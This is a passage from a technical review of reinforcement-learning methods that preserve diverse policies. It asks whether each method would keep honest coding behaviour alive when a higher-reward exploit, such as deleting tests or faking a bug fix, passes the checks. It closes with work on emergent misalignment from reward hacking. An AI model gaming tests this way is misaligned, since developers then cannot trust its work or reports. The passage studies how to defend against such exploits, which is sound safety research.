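Diversity Through Exclusion, a method from Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, applies fitness sharing inside a single agent. The agent has several sub-policies, called heads, on top of a shared network. For each episode, the algorithm picks one head at random to act. Every head estimates the value of an action in a given situation, meaning the total reward that should follow. If head i acted and the return was R, the loss is

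(Q_i − R)² + (Σ Q_j)²

where Q_i is the acting head's estimate and the sum runs over all the other heads. Minimising the first term moves the acting head's estimate towards the actual return. The second term trains the others on the same experience as if its reward had been zero, so a strategy that one head uses often comes to look worthless to the rest.

If two heads use the same strategy equally often, and the situation doesn't reveal which head is acting, each head's estimate settles at half the true return. In the two-behaviour example, two exploiting heads would each value the exploit at 0.5. If only one head switched to honest solving, it could value that behaviour at up to 0.6, so the estimates would favour switching. To that extent, the method can support a lower-reward behaviour.

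Early in training, the same mechanism would probably help the exploit. If both heads begin as honest solvers, each estimates the value of honest solving at 0.3. When one of them finds the exploit, its reward of 1.0 is 3.3 times that estimate, compared with 1.7 times without exclusion. Sunehag and colleagues designed the method to move agents from strategies that many policies find first to higher-reward strategies that take longer to find. Here, honest solving is the strategy found first, and exploiting an obscure flaw in the tests is the higher-reward alternative.

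In a maze experiment, green mushrooms gave a reward of 0.75 per step, blue ones 1.0 and a hard-to-reach red one 1.25, and an agent could eat only one mushroom per episode. All nine heads settled on blue with ordinary training, but when the extra loss term was added, five reached red, two stayed on blue and two stayed on green.

The two heads on green are the closest this experiment comes to the hard case, since green paid 60% as much as red. But the lower-paid strategy did not last in a second task, where agents moved simulated molecules. Bringing two red molecules together paid 0.15, again 60% of the 0.25 paid for two green ones. Ordinary training left all nine heads using red. With exclusion, two heads switched to green early and all nine eventually did. The researchers explain that heads can learn to recognise which of them is acting, after which each learns the full value of the best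 strategy and the exclusion fades. They consider this an advantage, because more heads can then practise that strategy.

In the hardest task, an agent could earn a small reward by holding one kind of molecule, or a much larger one by keeping two linked reaction cycles running. An ordinary agent never earned more than the small reward. Of the heads trained with exclusion, the one that received five times as many episodes as the others learned to run the cycles.

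*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) used real crowding for the same purpose. Its agents belong to species, each with one shared network, and live on islands that are separate copies of the game. After every episode, each species shifts its members towards the islands where they earned more. As an island becomes more crowded, the old strategy earns less there, which pushes agents to find another.

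In the game *Clamity*, agents swim from the centre of a map and may settle at any time to grow a shell and collect food. Settling immediately earns a modest reward, while distant nutrient patches pay more. Shells that touch collect nothing, so crowded agents have to spread out, and some discover the patches. The researchers then tested each species alone. Agents trained with changing population sizes consistently settled at the patches. Agents trained alone never learned to do so, even with an added reward for curiosity. Those trained in fixed groups of 32 learned the behaviour less reliably and later returned to settling immediately.

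The total size of each species is constant, so no species can die out, however little reward it earns. This protects a species' network but not its behaviour, because the members of an honest species would keep learning from reward. Once some of them found the exploit, the network they share could learn it.

### Specialists for different conditions

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, asks whether competition can produce specialists without any reward for variety. In the NichePopulation algorithm, eight learners choose among five methods of forecasting variables such as commodity prices, weather and traffic. Conditions switch between four to six regimes, such as rising and falling prices. In each round, only the learner with the best result updates its beliefs about which method works in the current regime and raises its recorded preference for that regime. An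 optional bonus multiplies a learner's reward in its preferred regime.

A specialisation index measures how concentrated a learner's preferences are, from 0 (no preference among regimes) to 1 (a single preferred regime). The index averaged 0.75 with the bonus and 0.33 without it, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. The populations also performed 26.5% better on average than a population in which every learner used the single best method.

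These comparisons leave the role of competition unclear. Li acknowledges that the study did not include a comparison with a group of learners without winner-take-all updates, which would separate the effect of competition from the effect of having several learners. The study also did not include a comparison with a system that always used the best method for the current regime. The three established multi-agent algorithms in the study scored much lower on the specialisation index, but they were designed to maximise reward, and Li did not tune them.

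The accompanying proof has an error that matters for coexistence. It assumes that learners specialising in the same regime divide its reward, and wrongly concludes that two learners with identical preferences can never be in equilibrium when learners outnumber regimes. If eight learners are spread evenly over four equally valuable regimes, each receives half of a regime's reward and would receive only a third by moving. This is an equilibrium, even though every learner has a partner with identical preferences. The proof subtracts the newcomer from the number of competitors in its new regime when it should add it.

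More importantly, the niches in this study are external conditions in which different methods work best. Honest solving and the exploit compete on the same tasks, and the exploit does at least as well on all of them. Li notes that learners gain nothing by specialising in different methods if one method dominates in every regime. Under winner-take-all updates, an honest learner could at best tie with the exploiters, so honest solving would need some checks that the exploit cannot pass, as it does under M2N2.

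### Variety only near the top

Another group of methods rewards variety explicitly, but only among policies that score almost as well as the best one. In SMERL, a method from Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, a single network receives an extra input z, and each value of z produces a different policy. A second network tries to guess z from the situations the policy visits. Policies that are easy to tell apart earn a diversity reward, but only if their return satisfies

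return ≥ R* − ε

where R* is the best return of an agent trained on task reward alone and ε is the permitted shortfall. Below that level, a policy receives only the task reward.

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that makes a set of policies as different as possible while requiring each one to earn at least α times the best value. The first policy trains on task reward alone, and its average reward is used to estimate that best value. For every other policy, the algorithm puts more weight on task reward when the policy is below the threshold and more on diversity when it is above. The diversity reward encourages each policy to differ from the one most similar to it, as measured by average features such as joint positions and speeds. An optional second term brings policies closer together if they become too different.

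With α at 0.9, ten policies for a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either leg, or to stamp, among other variations. Lower values of α allowed more variety. A varied set of policies is useful when conditions change. The researchers disturbed the walker, for instance by disabling some of its joints, tried each policy ten times and kept the best. Under large disturbances, the chosen policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as one trained without diversity.

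In the two-behaviour example, the policy trained on reward alone learns to exploit and earns a reward of 1.0. A threshold of 90% then requires every other policy to earn at least 0.9, but honest solving earns only 0.6. DOMiNO would therefore increase the weight on task reward until the honest policy also learned to exploit. SMERL would have the same effect for any ε below 0.4.

A policy could still meet the threshold by solving some tasks honestly and exploiting the rest. If it solves a fraction q of the tasks honestly, its reward is 1 − 0.4q, so q can be at most (1 − α) / 0.4.

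| Threshold α | Largest fraction solved honestly |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 admits a fully honest policy, but it also admits an exploiter that fails 40% of the time. The diversity reward might favour the exploiter if its features looked more unusual. The choice of features therefore matters as much here as the choice of behaviour descriptor does in MAP-Elites.

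The threshold can also change suddenly during training. While the first policy is still honest and earns 0.6, the others need only 0.54, which honest policies reach easily. Once the first policy finds the exploit, the threshold rises to 0.9, which puts pressure on the others to use the exploit too. Zahavy and colleagues also tried basing the threshold on whichever policy in the set was best, and found little difference in their tasks. That version would be riskier when an exploit is available, because any policy that found it could raise the threshold for all the others.

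Developers could avoid this by setting the threshold from a policy they have verified as honest. With a reference value of 0.6 and α at 0.9, the threshold would be 0.54. Exploiters would meet it too, but discovering them would no longer disqualify honest policies from a diversity reward.

The later paper *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) also describes DOMiNO's standard as based on a first policy that ignores diversity. An alternative is to reverse the constraint, so that each policy must show a specified behaviour and maximises its reward within that limit. Whether an honest policy survives would then not depend on the exploit's reward. As with a reserved cell in MAP-Elites, this works only if the specification excludes every exploit.

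SMERL is meant to keep alternative policies ready in case the best route becomes blocked. Repairing the tests would block the exploit, so a set that had kept honest solving would then earn more reward than one that hadn't. But SMERL's guarantee covers only changed environments whose best policy would have earned within ε of the maximum reward in the original environment. If honest solving earns 0.4 less than the exploit and ε is smaller than 0.4, the repaired tests fall outside the guarantee, and the set may contain no honest policy when developers need one.

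### Usefulness to others

A low-scoring agent can sometimes survive because others do better when it is present. Leibo and colleagues built a second game, *Allelopathy*, in which agents eat two types of shrub and each type suppresses the growth of the other. An agent gets more reward per shrub the longer it keeps to one type, and the reward drops to 1 when it switches. In one version, the reward for a shrub is at most 8 for type A and up to 250 for type B. Specialists in B get much more reward, but each kind of specialist helps the other by eating the shrubs that suppress the other's food.

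Populations of four species whose numbers could change earned more reward, in total and per agent, than populations with one species or with fixed numbers. The researchers attribute this to partnerships between specialists, which are easier to form when each network has to learn only one role. They report returns, population sizes and the number of switches, which do not show directly how many low-reward specialists survived. Agents may also have stayed in the lower-reward role because an agent that switches from A to B earns less until it has eaten several B shrubs in a row.

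Being useful to a team can protect a low-scoring policy, depending on who receives the benefit. Suppose a fraction p of the team is honest, and their help gives every member an equal gain of b × p. Honest solvers then earn 0.6 + bp and exploiters earn 1.0 + bp. The gap stays at 0.4, so honest solving declines even though the team loses useful help.

If each type instead benefits from the other's presence, as in *Allelopathy*, honest solvers earn 0.6 + b(1 − p) and exploiters earn 1.0 + bp. The benefit b has the same effect as the penalty c for being common in the ecological comparison, so honest solving recovers from rarity if b is above 0.4.

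Selecting whole teams is another way to reward help that benefits every member. The team's average reward in the first case is 1 + (b − 0.4) × p, so teams with more honest members score higher if b exceeds 0.4. Exploiters would still earn more than honest members within each team, so selection between teams would have to be strong enough to offset this. The benefit would also have to be included in the reward. If honest members mainly prevent faults that the tests miss, b is effectively zero in training.

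#### Keeping opponents in a league

League training keeps low scorers for a different reason, to expose weaknesses in stronger policies. It developed from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against its current self. Such a program can cycle through strategies without becoming harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, it may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Leibo and colleagues note that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and other systems avoided such cycles because they had to defeat all their previous versions as well as the latest one. Later leagues, such as the one used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, added opponents trained to find flaws in the main players.

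An old opponent can be worth keeping even if its score is low. If nearly every policy plays paper, one that always plays rock loses almost every game. But it beats any policy that switches to scissors, so deleting it would remove the evidence that scissors has a weakness. Developers can store a frozen copy, which no longer learns and so cannot drift towards a higher-reward strategy.

An honest coding policy's presence in training does not by itself make exploits fail the tests. Developers could have the policy write additional tests or review other policies' patches, and judge it by how many exploits it catches. It would then stay in training even if it solved only 60% of tasks itself. Someone would have to confirm that the rejected patches were exploits, because a reviewer rewarded for every rejection could also do well by rejecting sound patches.

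A league can also store an honest policy that has stopped being useful. Once the main policy no longer uses the exploit that the honest policy detects, it learns little from further matches between them. But storing a copy of the honest policy takes almost no resources, and developers can bring it back if the exploit reappears. The frozen copy's skills don't improve, so developers may have to resume its training under better tests before it can do current work.

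### Choosing the policy to deploy

An honest policy that survives training must still be chosen for release, and most of these methods choose by reward. Population-based training returns the highest-scoring policy. Sunehag and colleagues suggest using the head with the best recent performance. SMERL tries each policy once in the new environment and keeps the one with the highest return, and the DOMiNO experiments used a similar rule. In the two-behaviour example, each of these rules would almost always pick an exploiter if one were available. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a method which finds many ways to optimise a reward is limited by how well that reward matches the intended task.

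Population-based training can select networks by a different measure from the one used to train them. In machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected networks by a standard score of translation quality that training could not usually optimise directly. They also illustrated the method with a simple function of two variables that has a maximum of 1.2. Two learners trained only on a distorted version of the function, but the algorithm compared them by its true value. The learners stopped at about 0.4 when they never copied each other, but reached the maximum when the weaker one copied the stronger every four steps and slightly changed its direction.

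This is encouraging, but the illustration is much easier than a case with an exploit. Every training step on the distorted function also raised the true value, though not in the most useful direction, whereas an exploit raises the reward while reducing honest work. Selecting by audited honesty would favour honest policies at each round of copying, but training on the flawed reward would move all of them towards the exploit between rounds. Freezing the honest policies before the final choice avoids that problem.

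Auditing only at the end also takes relatively little work, although the amount depends on the number of candidates. Suppose one of 20 policies is honest and the other 19 cheat in 10% of their answers that pass the tests. Auditing 29 passing answers from any one of these 19 policies would miss its cheating less than 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them goes undetected is about 60%. To reduce that chance to below 5%, auditors would have to check 57 answers per policy, or 1,140 in total, assuming that they recognise every exploit in the answers they check.

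These final audits should differ from any used to guide training. In their image-generation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues used one quality score to select networks and another to report results, because selecting by the reported score might have overfitted the networks to it. Repeatedly selecting policies with the same audit would likewise favour those whose cheating it misses.

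## Language-model training that protects minority solutions

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks often makes a language model settle on one way of solving each problem. Researchers usually detect this by comparing Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training tends to raise Pass@1 while Pass@k stagnates or falls, because a model that repeats one method gains little from extra attempts.

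Several methods try to preserve the rarer solutions, most of which are correct answers that earn the full reward. Honest solving in the two-behaviour example is harder to preserve because it earns less than the exploit.

### Larger updates for rarer correct answers

Lochab and colleagues, who traced how GRPO lets one correct answer crowd out others, designed Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) to prevent it. Its objective is

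log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the probability that the policy gives a correct answer, q describes how the policy divides that probability among the correct answers, and u is the uniform distribution over those answers. The KL term measures how far q is from u, and τ sets its weight. The paper proves that, for any positive τ, the best policy is always correct and gives every correct answer equally often.

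In training, UCPO leaves failed rollouts alone and redistributes the positive advantage that GRPO would give to the correct ones. In a group with n correct rollouts, rollout i receives

n × A⁺ × [(1 − τ) / n + τ × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ)]

where A⁺ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and qᵢ is the rollout's probability relative to the other correct ones. Suppose eight of ten correct rollouts give a common answer, and two give an answer that is a quarter as probable. Under GRPO, the common answer receives 8 × A⁺ in total and the rare one 2 × A⁺. With τ at 0.5, each common rollout receives 0.81 × A⁺ and each rare one 1.75 × A⁺, so the totals become 6.5 and 3.5.

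The common answer still gets more reinforcement in total, so its lead keeps growing, but at half the speed, if each answer has its own softmax score. The objective would eventually reverse the imbalance, but the training rule doesn't because it multiplies the balancing effect by A⁺, which shrinks towards zero as failures disappear. UCPO is therefore probably better at slowing the loss of variety than at restoring lost variety.

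Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. They compared UCPO with GRPO and five other methods for preserving variety. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, Pass@1 | UCPO, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@64 | Best other method, Pass@64 | UCPO, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
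| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO had the highest Pass@64 for every model, but by a small margin. Its largest improvement over GRPO on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 13 percentage points, or four problems out of 30. A more direct measure of variety is the fraction of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. This averaged 21.5% under UCPO and 18.2% under GRPO. An entropy bonus lowered it to 15.4%.

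### Growing several strategies together

UCPO judges rarity by the probability of each complete answer, so two wordings of one method count as different answers. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li instead group answers by how they respond to training. For each sampled answer i, let Uᵢ be the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The coupling between answers i and j is

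Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

If the coupling Kᵢⱼ between answers i and j is positive, reinforcing j also makes i more probable. Answer j belongs to i's neighbourhood if Kᵢⱼ is positive and the two answers' couplings with every answer in the sample match to within a small fraction ε of the largest coupling. A strategy is a set of answers with identical neighbourhoods.

Requiring identical neighbourhoods prevents the chaining that merged unrelated texts in Shelar and Desell's experiment. The definition is also somewhat ecological, since it classifies answers by how they affect one another's growth, not by how they look.

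To test whether these strategies match what people would call methods, Huang and colleagues had another language model classify correct solutions to mathematics problems by method. Solutions using the same method were much more positively coupled than solutions using different ones. The researchers could therefore use method names as a stand-in for strategies, which takes far less computation than comparing gradients.

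#### The collapse theorem

Their main theorem concerns GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100% for about 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate. It also assumes that the answer length in tokens, L, is large and that L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³. Under these assumptions, for any given prompt, one strategy very probably holds nearly all of the policy's probability after a short initial period and for the rest of those updates.

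A second theorem is meant to show why this harms accuracy. It states that the number of usable strategies across a test set must be at least of the order of

m × N^(P − γ)

where N is the number of problems, m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had before training, P is accuracy, and γ is a small allowance for problems whose answers coincide. Huang and colleagues argue that training shrinks the left side until it can no longer support the right, at which point accuracy must fall.

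The second theorem is too weak to support that conclusion by itself. The constant in its proof keeps the required number of strategies below 2 × N^(P − γ). With 500 problems and 80% accuracy, that is at most about 290 strategies, but a model that kept only one strategy per problem would still have 500. Narrowing to one strategy per problem is therefore compatible with high accuracy, as one would expect if the surviving strategy works.

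The experimental evidence for a link is stronger. In Huang and colleagues' runs, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly under GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GRPO with either of two penalties, in both of the model families they tried. They also developed a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. It uses vᵢ, the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the network's output scores:

|Σ vᵢ|² / Σ |vᵢ|²

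The index is about 1 when the answers in a group are unrelated and equals the group size when their gradients are identical. In a GRPO run, it crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. A developer could use it to notice that some strategy is taking over, but not to tell whether that strategy is an exploit.

#### Mesh Learning

The remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. First, a separate language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each training problem, leaving out calculations and answers. The policy then attempts the problem with each description in turn. This keeps unusual methods in the samples even when the policy would rarely choose them unprompted.

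The second part balances the strategies' growth. For each strategy, the algorithm averages the log-probabilities of its correct answers and subtracts the average for the same answers under the model as it stood before training. A softmax converts these differences into shares p₁ to pₘ, and the penalty is

μ × KL(uniform ‖ p)

The penalty's gradient changes the log-probability of strategy i in proportion to 1/m − pᵢ, where m is the number of strategies and pᵢ is strategy i's share in a softmax over how much each strategy's log-probability has risen from its starting value. If one strategy's log-probability has risen by 1 and another's by 3, their shares are 12% and 88%, so the penalty pushes the first up and the second down. If both have risen equally, the penalty has no effect. Measuring each strategy against its own starting value avoids a bias against strategies that need long answers.

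| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | Best baseline | Mesh Learning | Qwen3-4B: GRPO | Best baseline | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 33.4% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 38.9% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

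In the language-model experiments, the baselines for Mesh Learning are GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B scored 56.4% with Mesh Learning, 52.2% with DAPO and 48.4% with GRPO.

Adding the descriptions alone to GRPO did little, leaving Qwen3-4B at 43.3% on AIME 2026. Most of the gain there therefore came from combining them with the balancing penalty. Every correct answer earned the same reward, but strategies that succeeded less often had lower average rewards.

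#### Fixed penalties and large reward gaps

Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed-weight penalty cannot stop one strategy from taking over when the reward gap is large enough. If each strategy's reward is constant, then for any small ε, the best-rewarded strategy holds at least 1 − ε of the probability once the ratio of reward gap to penalty weight exceeds some finite threshold. The result covers reverse KL, forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two.

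Their formulas give the following results for the two-behaviour example when half of the reference policy's answers are honest.

| Penalty | Honest share at a weight of 0.1 | Reward gap at which the exploit reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11% | 9.5 × the weight |
| Reverse KL | 1.8% | 2.9 × the weight |
| JS | 0.01% | 1.0 × the weight |

JS protects honest solving least because its penalty for abandoning a behaviour is so small. A policy that drops honest solving completely incurs a penalty of 0.22 times the weight, less than a third of the reverse-KL penalty. None of the three penalties lets the honest share reach zero, but it can become too small to matter.

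This result can also apply to Mesh Learning. If the reference policy uses all strategies equally often, the balancing penalty is the same as forward KL applied to strategies, so a large reward gap can overwhelm it too. Huang and colleagues prove that balancing preserves every strategy if the training dynamics have an equilibrium that includes them all, but they do not claim that such an equilibrium exists in general.

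### Rehearsing problems the model can already solve

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid competition with the reward by not applying the reward to the problems they want to protect. Before training with their method, DPH-RL, the model answers every problem eight times. Problems that it solves almost every time go into a "near-perfect" set, along with some of its correct answers.

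During training, the problems in this set carry no reward. Instead, a forward-KL or JS loss keeps the stored answers probable, which works as a kind of rehearsal. The forward-KL version amounts to imitating the stored answers. The model trains on the remaining problems with ordinary rewards and no penalty, so it can change how it approaches them.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries using the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, Spider (another set of database questions), and mathematics. The "one answer" columns show accuracy when the model always chose the most probable next word.

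| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
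| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Rehearsal preserved the model's mathematical ability almost completely, even though the stored answers were all database queries. On database questions, it reduced the loss of variety but did not eliminate it, and Pass@16 stayed below the untrained model's.

Rehearsing a small set of problems gave most of the benefit. When the researchers stored only the 692 of 8,958 problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight, Pass@16 was 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider. Rehearsing the whole dataset while also training on it for reward raised Pass@16 further, to 76.6% on Bird, but one-answer accuracy fell below GRPO's.

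### When the majority is wrong

The methods so far protect an answer only if it passes a check. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains models without any check, which is closer to the hard case. An earlier method, TTRL, treats the most common answer in a group as correct and rewards rollouts that agree with it. When the majority is wrong, a correct minority answer earns less reward than the wrong one.

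Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but also rewards novelty. An answer that agrees with the majority earns between 0.5 and 1, and a valid answer that disagrees earns between −1 and −0.5. An answer's position within its range depends on

1 − 0.5 × (mean similarity to its own side) − 0.5 × (highest similarity to any other answer)

EVOL-RL measures similarity by comparing numerical summaries of the reasoning, then rescales the scores separately for majority and minority answers. It also adds an entropy bonus and lets rare, highly rewarded answers gain probability faster than usual.

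A correct answer in the minority therefore earns at least 1.0 less than a wrong answer in the majority. Novelty usually reduces the training pressure against the minority answer but doesn't reverse it. With average novelty in both the majority and the minority, even the most novel minority answer gets a positive advantage only if the majority answer makes up less than a sixth of the group.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the MATH-500 problems without their solutions. To measure how often a correction was still possible, they counted how many of the problems with a wrong majority answer also had at least one correct minority answer.

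| Training step | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 50.1% |
| 40 | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| 105 | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| 180 | 34.4% | 50.9% |

At step 105, a correct minority answer was available for 38.3% of such problems under TTRL and 55.5% under EVOL-RL. Both runs started from the same model, so the 3.5-point difference at step 0 roughly indicates the measurement noise, and the later differences are much larger. Over the full run, availability stayed roughly steady under EVOL-RL but fell by about a quarter under TTRL.

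This is the best evidence among these methods that a lower-reward answer can persist inside one model. But availability requires only one correct answer in a group, so it does not measure what share of the answers were correct. The set of problems with a wrong majority also changes during training. Because the comparison tests the complete method, the entropy bonus or EVOL-RL's longer answers may have contributed more than the novelty reward. Those answers averaged 1,983 tokens at step 105, compared with 488 under TTRL.

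Accuracy also improved. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, Pass@1 was 16.1% with EVOL-RL and 7.2% with TTRL, and Pass@16 was 41.9% and 29.9%. In a separate run on AIME 2024 problems, another language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged that 22% of pairs used different approaches after training, up from 11% before, though it compared only 51 and 25 pairs, respectively.

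### When an exploit passes the check

None of these studies trains a model to keep an aligned behaviour that earns less reward than an exploit. The closest cases are those where most answers are wrong and a minority are correct, but the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, not exploits. How the methods would handle an exploit that earns more therefore has to be inferred from their rules.

UCPO would help a rare exploit. In the earlier example with ten correct rollouts, suppose the eight common ones are honest fixes and the two rare ones are exploits that pass the tests. UCPO then gives the exploits 75% more reinforcement than GRPO would. Any bonus for unusual accepted answers would also favour exploits at first, because an exploit is unusual when a model first discovers it.

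Once the exploit is common, UCPO still cannot bring honest solving back if the pass rates stay fixed. In the earlier group of five successful exploits, three honest successes and two honest failures, each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure −2, so the successes total 4 and the failures −4. Even if UCPO gave all 4 units of positive advantage to the three honest successes, this would only cancel the two honest failures, and any smaller share would leave honest solving with a net loss.

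The UCPO objective would preserve honest solving better than this training rule. If it treated all honest successes as one answer and all exploits as another, its optimum at τ = 0.5 would keep honest solving at 39% of rollouts. But it counts each answer separately, so an exploit that the policy can write in many ways would receive a larger share of rollouts.

Zhou and colleagues also added their components to ordinary GRPO, with a real answer check in place of the majority vote, and Pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose by 12.7 points. But the novelty reward has a similar problem with honest failures. Suppose the same reward ranges apply to the coding example after the exploit has become common. An honest success earns at most 1 and an honest failure at most −0.5, so honest solving with a 60% pass rate averages at most 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the exploit earns at least 0.5. Honest solving could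 recover only if it passed more than two thirds of the time.

Mesh Learning could keep honest attempts in the samples if some of its descriptions named honest methods, such as finding and correcting the faulty function. However, the algorithm classifies each answer by the strategy described in its prompt, not by what the answer does. A policy given four different descriptions might delete the tests every time. The balancing penalty would then count these answers as four equally successful strategies and would not discourage the exploit.

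DPH-RL looks the most adaptable to cases where exploits earn more reward than aligned behaviour, because the reward gap has no direct effect on problems that carry no reward. Its weakness is the choice of stored answers. If half of the initial model's answers are exploits that always pass and half are honest attempts that pass 60% of the time, 62.5% of accepted answers are exploits, and rehearsal would preserve that proportion. However, developers can inspect the stored answers before training. The smallest version has 5,536 of them, eight for each of 692 problems, and developers need to check them only once.

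Even with a clean rehearsal set, DPH-RL does not restrain exploits on the harder problems, where honest solving earns the least reward. The model might solve easy problems honestly and cheat on hard ones, or the cheating might spread to the easy ones despite the rehearsal. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by training on a flawed test suite with an audited rehearsal set and measuring exploits separately on easy and hard problems.

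### Moral reasoning and creative writing

Preserving variety is a disadvantage when the best answers are already alike. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected moral questions to need methods that preserve variety, since people with different values can defend different answers. They compared FlowRL with four reward-maximising algorithms. FlowRL aims to give each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that lower-scoring answers keep some probability.

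The models answered moral dilemmas and questions about ethical theories. A small judge model, trained to imitate how GPT-5 applies expert-written criteria, supplied the rewards. The table gives average scores over eight answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
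| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO, which maximises reward, performed best throughout, but FlowRL, which preserves variety, beat GRPO and PPO everywhere. Preserving variety therefore had no clear advantage, though it did not always lose to reward maximisation. FlowRL was the only variety-preserving method tested, which limits what can be concluded.

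Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how high-reward answers are distributed. When they mapped 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions, the answers to moral questions clustered more tightly than those to mathematics problems. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger had to choose between praising a poor dress and losing a brand's support. All six sampled answers, from three training methods, recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

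Ordinary training is enough when the reward already favours the behaviour developers want, as it may have done here, and a variety-preserving method then spends effort on worse answers. This is a sound objection to using such methods everywhere, but it is weaker when the reward favours an exploit, because the purpose is then to keep lower-scoring answers. The scores also don't measure whether the model lost defensible minority views, since they average the quality of eight answers regardless of how much the answers differ. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on only 69% of decisions about ethical theories, so it may have missed some good but unusual answers.

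*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that outputs became much less varied on tasks that involve differing values. In one line of models, variety fell by 78% and 79% on two such tasks. The paper attributes this to training on the outputs of only two teacher models. The outputs lost more variety in meaning than in wording, so counting different words would have missed most of the loss.

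In creative writing, a training method can preserve variety by one measure and lose it by another. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of stories: the emotional arc (how the mood develops) and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the researchers used training techniques designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually evaluate such techniques by measuring variety in word choice or in numerical summaries of meaning, and both measures can miss that every story follows the same arc. The paper's preliminary explanation is that models exploited preferences implicit in the training signal, which training then amplified.

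Numerical summaries of solutions seem to reflect real differences in method, at least in mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model judge pairs of solutions, its judgments matched their similarity measure 84% of the time. Nobody has shown the same for honest and dishonest code, where a patch that fixes a bug and one that fakes the fix may differ by a single line.

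## Keeping honest behaviour apart by context or by parameters

A developer who cannot stop a model from learning an exploit may still be able to confine it to a context that occurs only in training, such as a sentence added to the training prompts, or to a set of weights that the developer deletes before release. In ecological terms, the exploit and honest behaviour would occupy separate niches. This comparison is an interpretation and fits some methods better than others. The researchers who test these methods write about selective generalisation and localisation rather than niches.

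### How hacking spreads beyond its task

Confinement matters because learning to hack on programming tasks can change what a model does elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks through invented documents or the prompt, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

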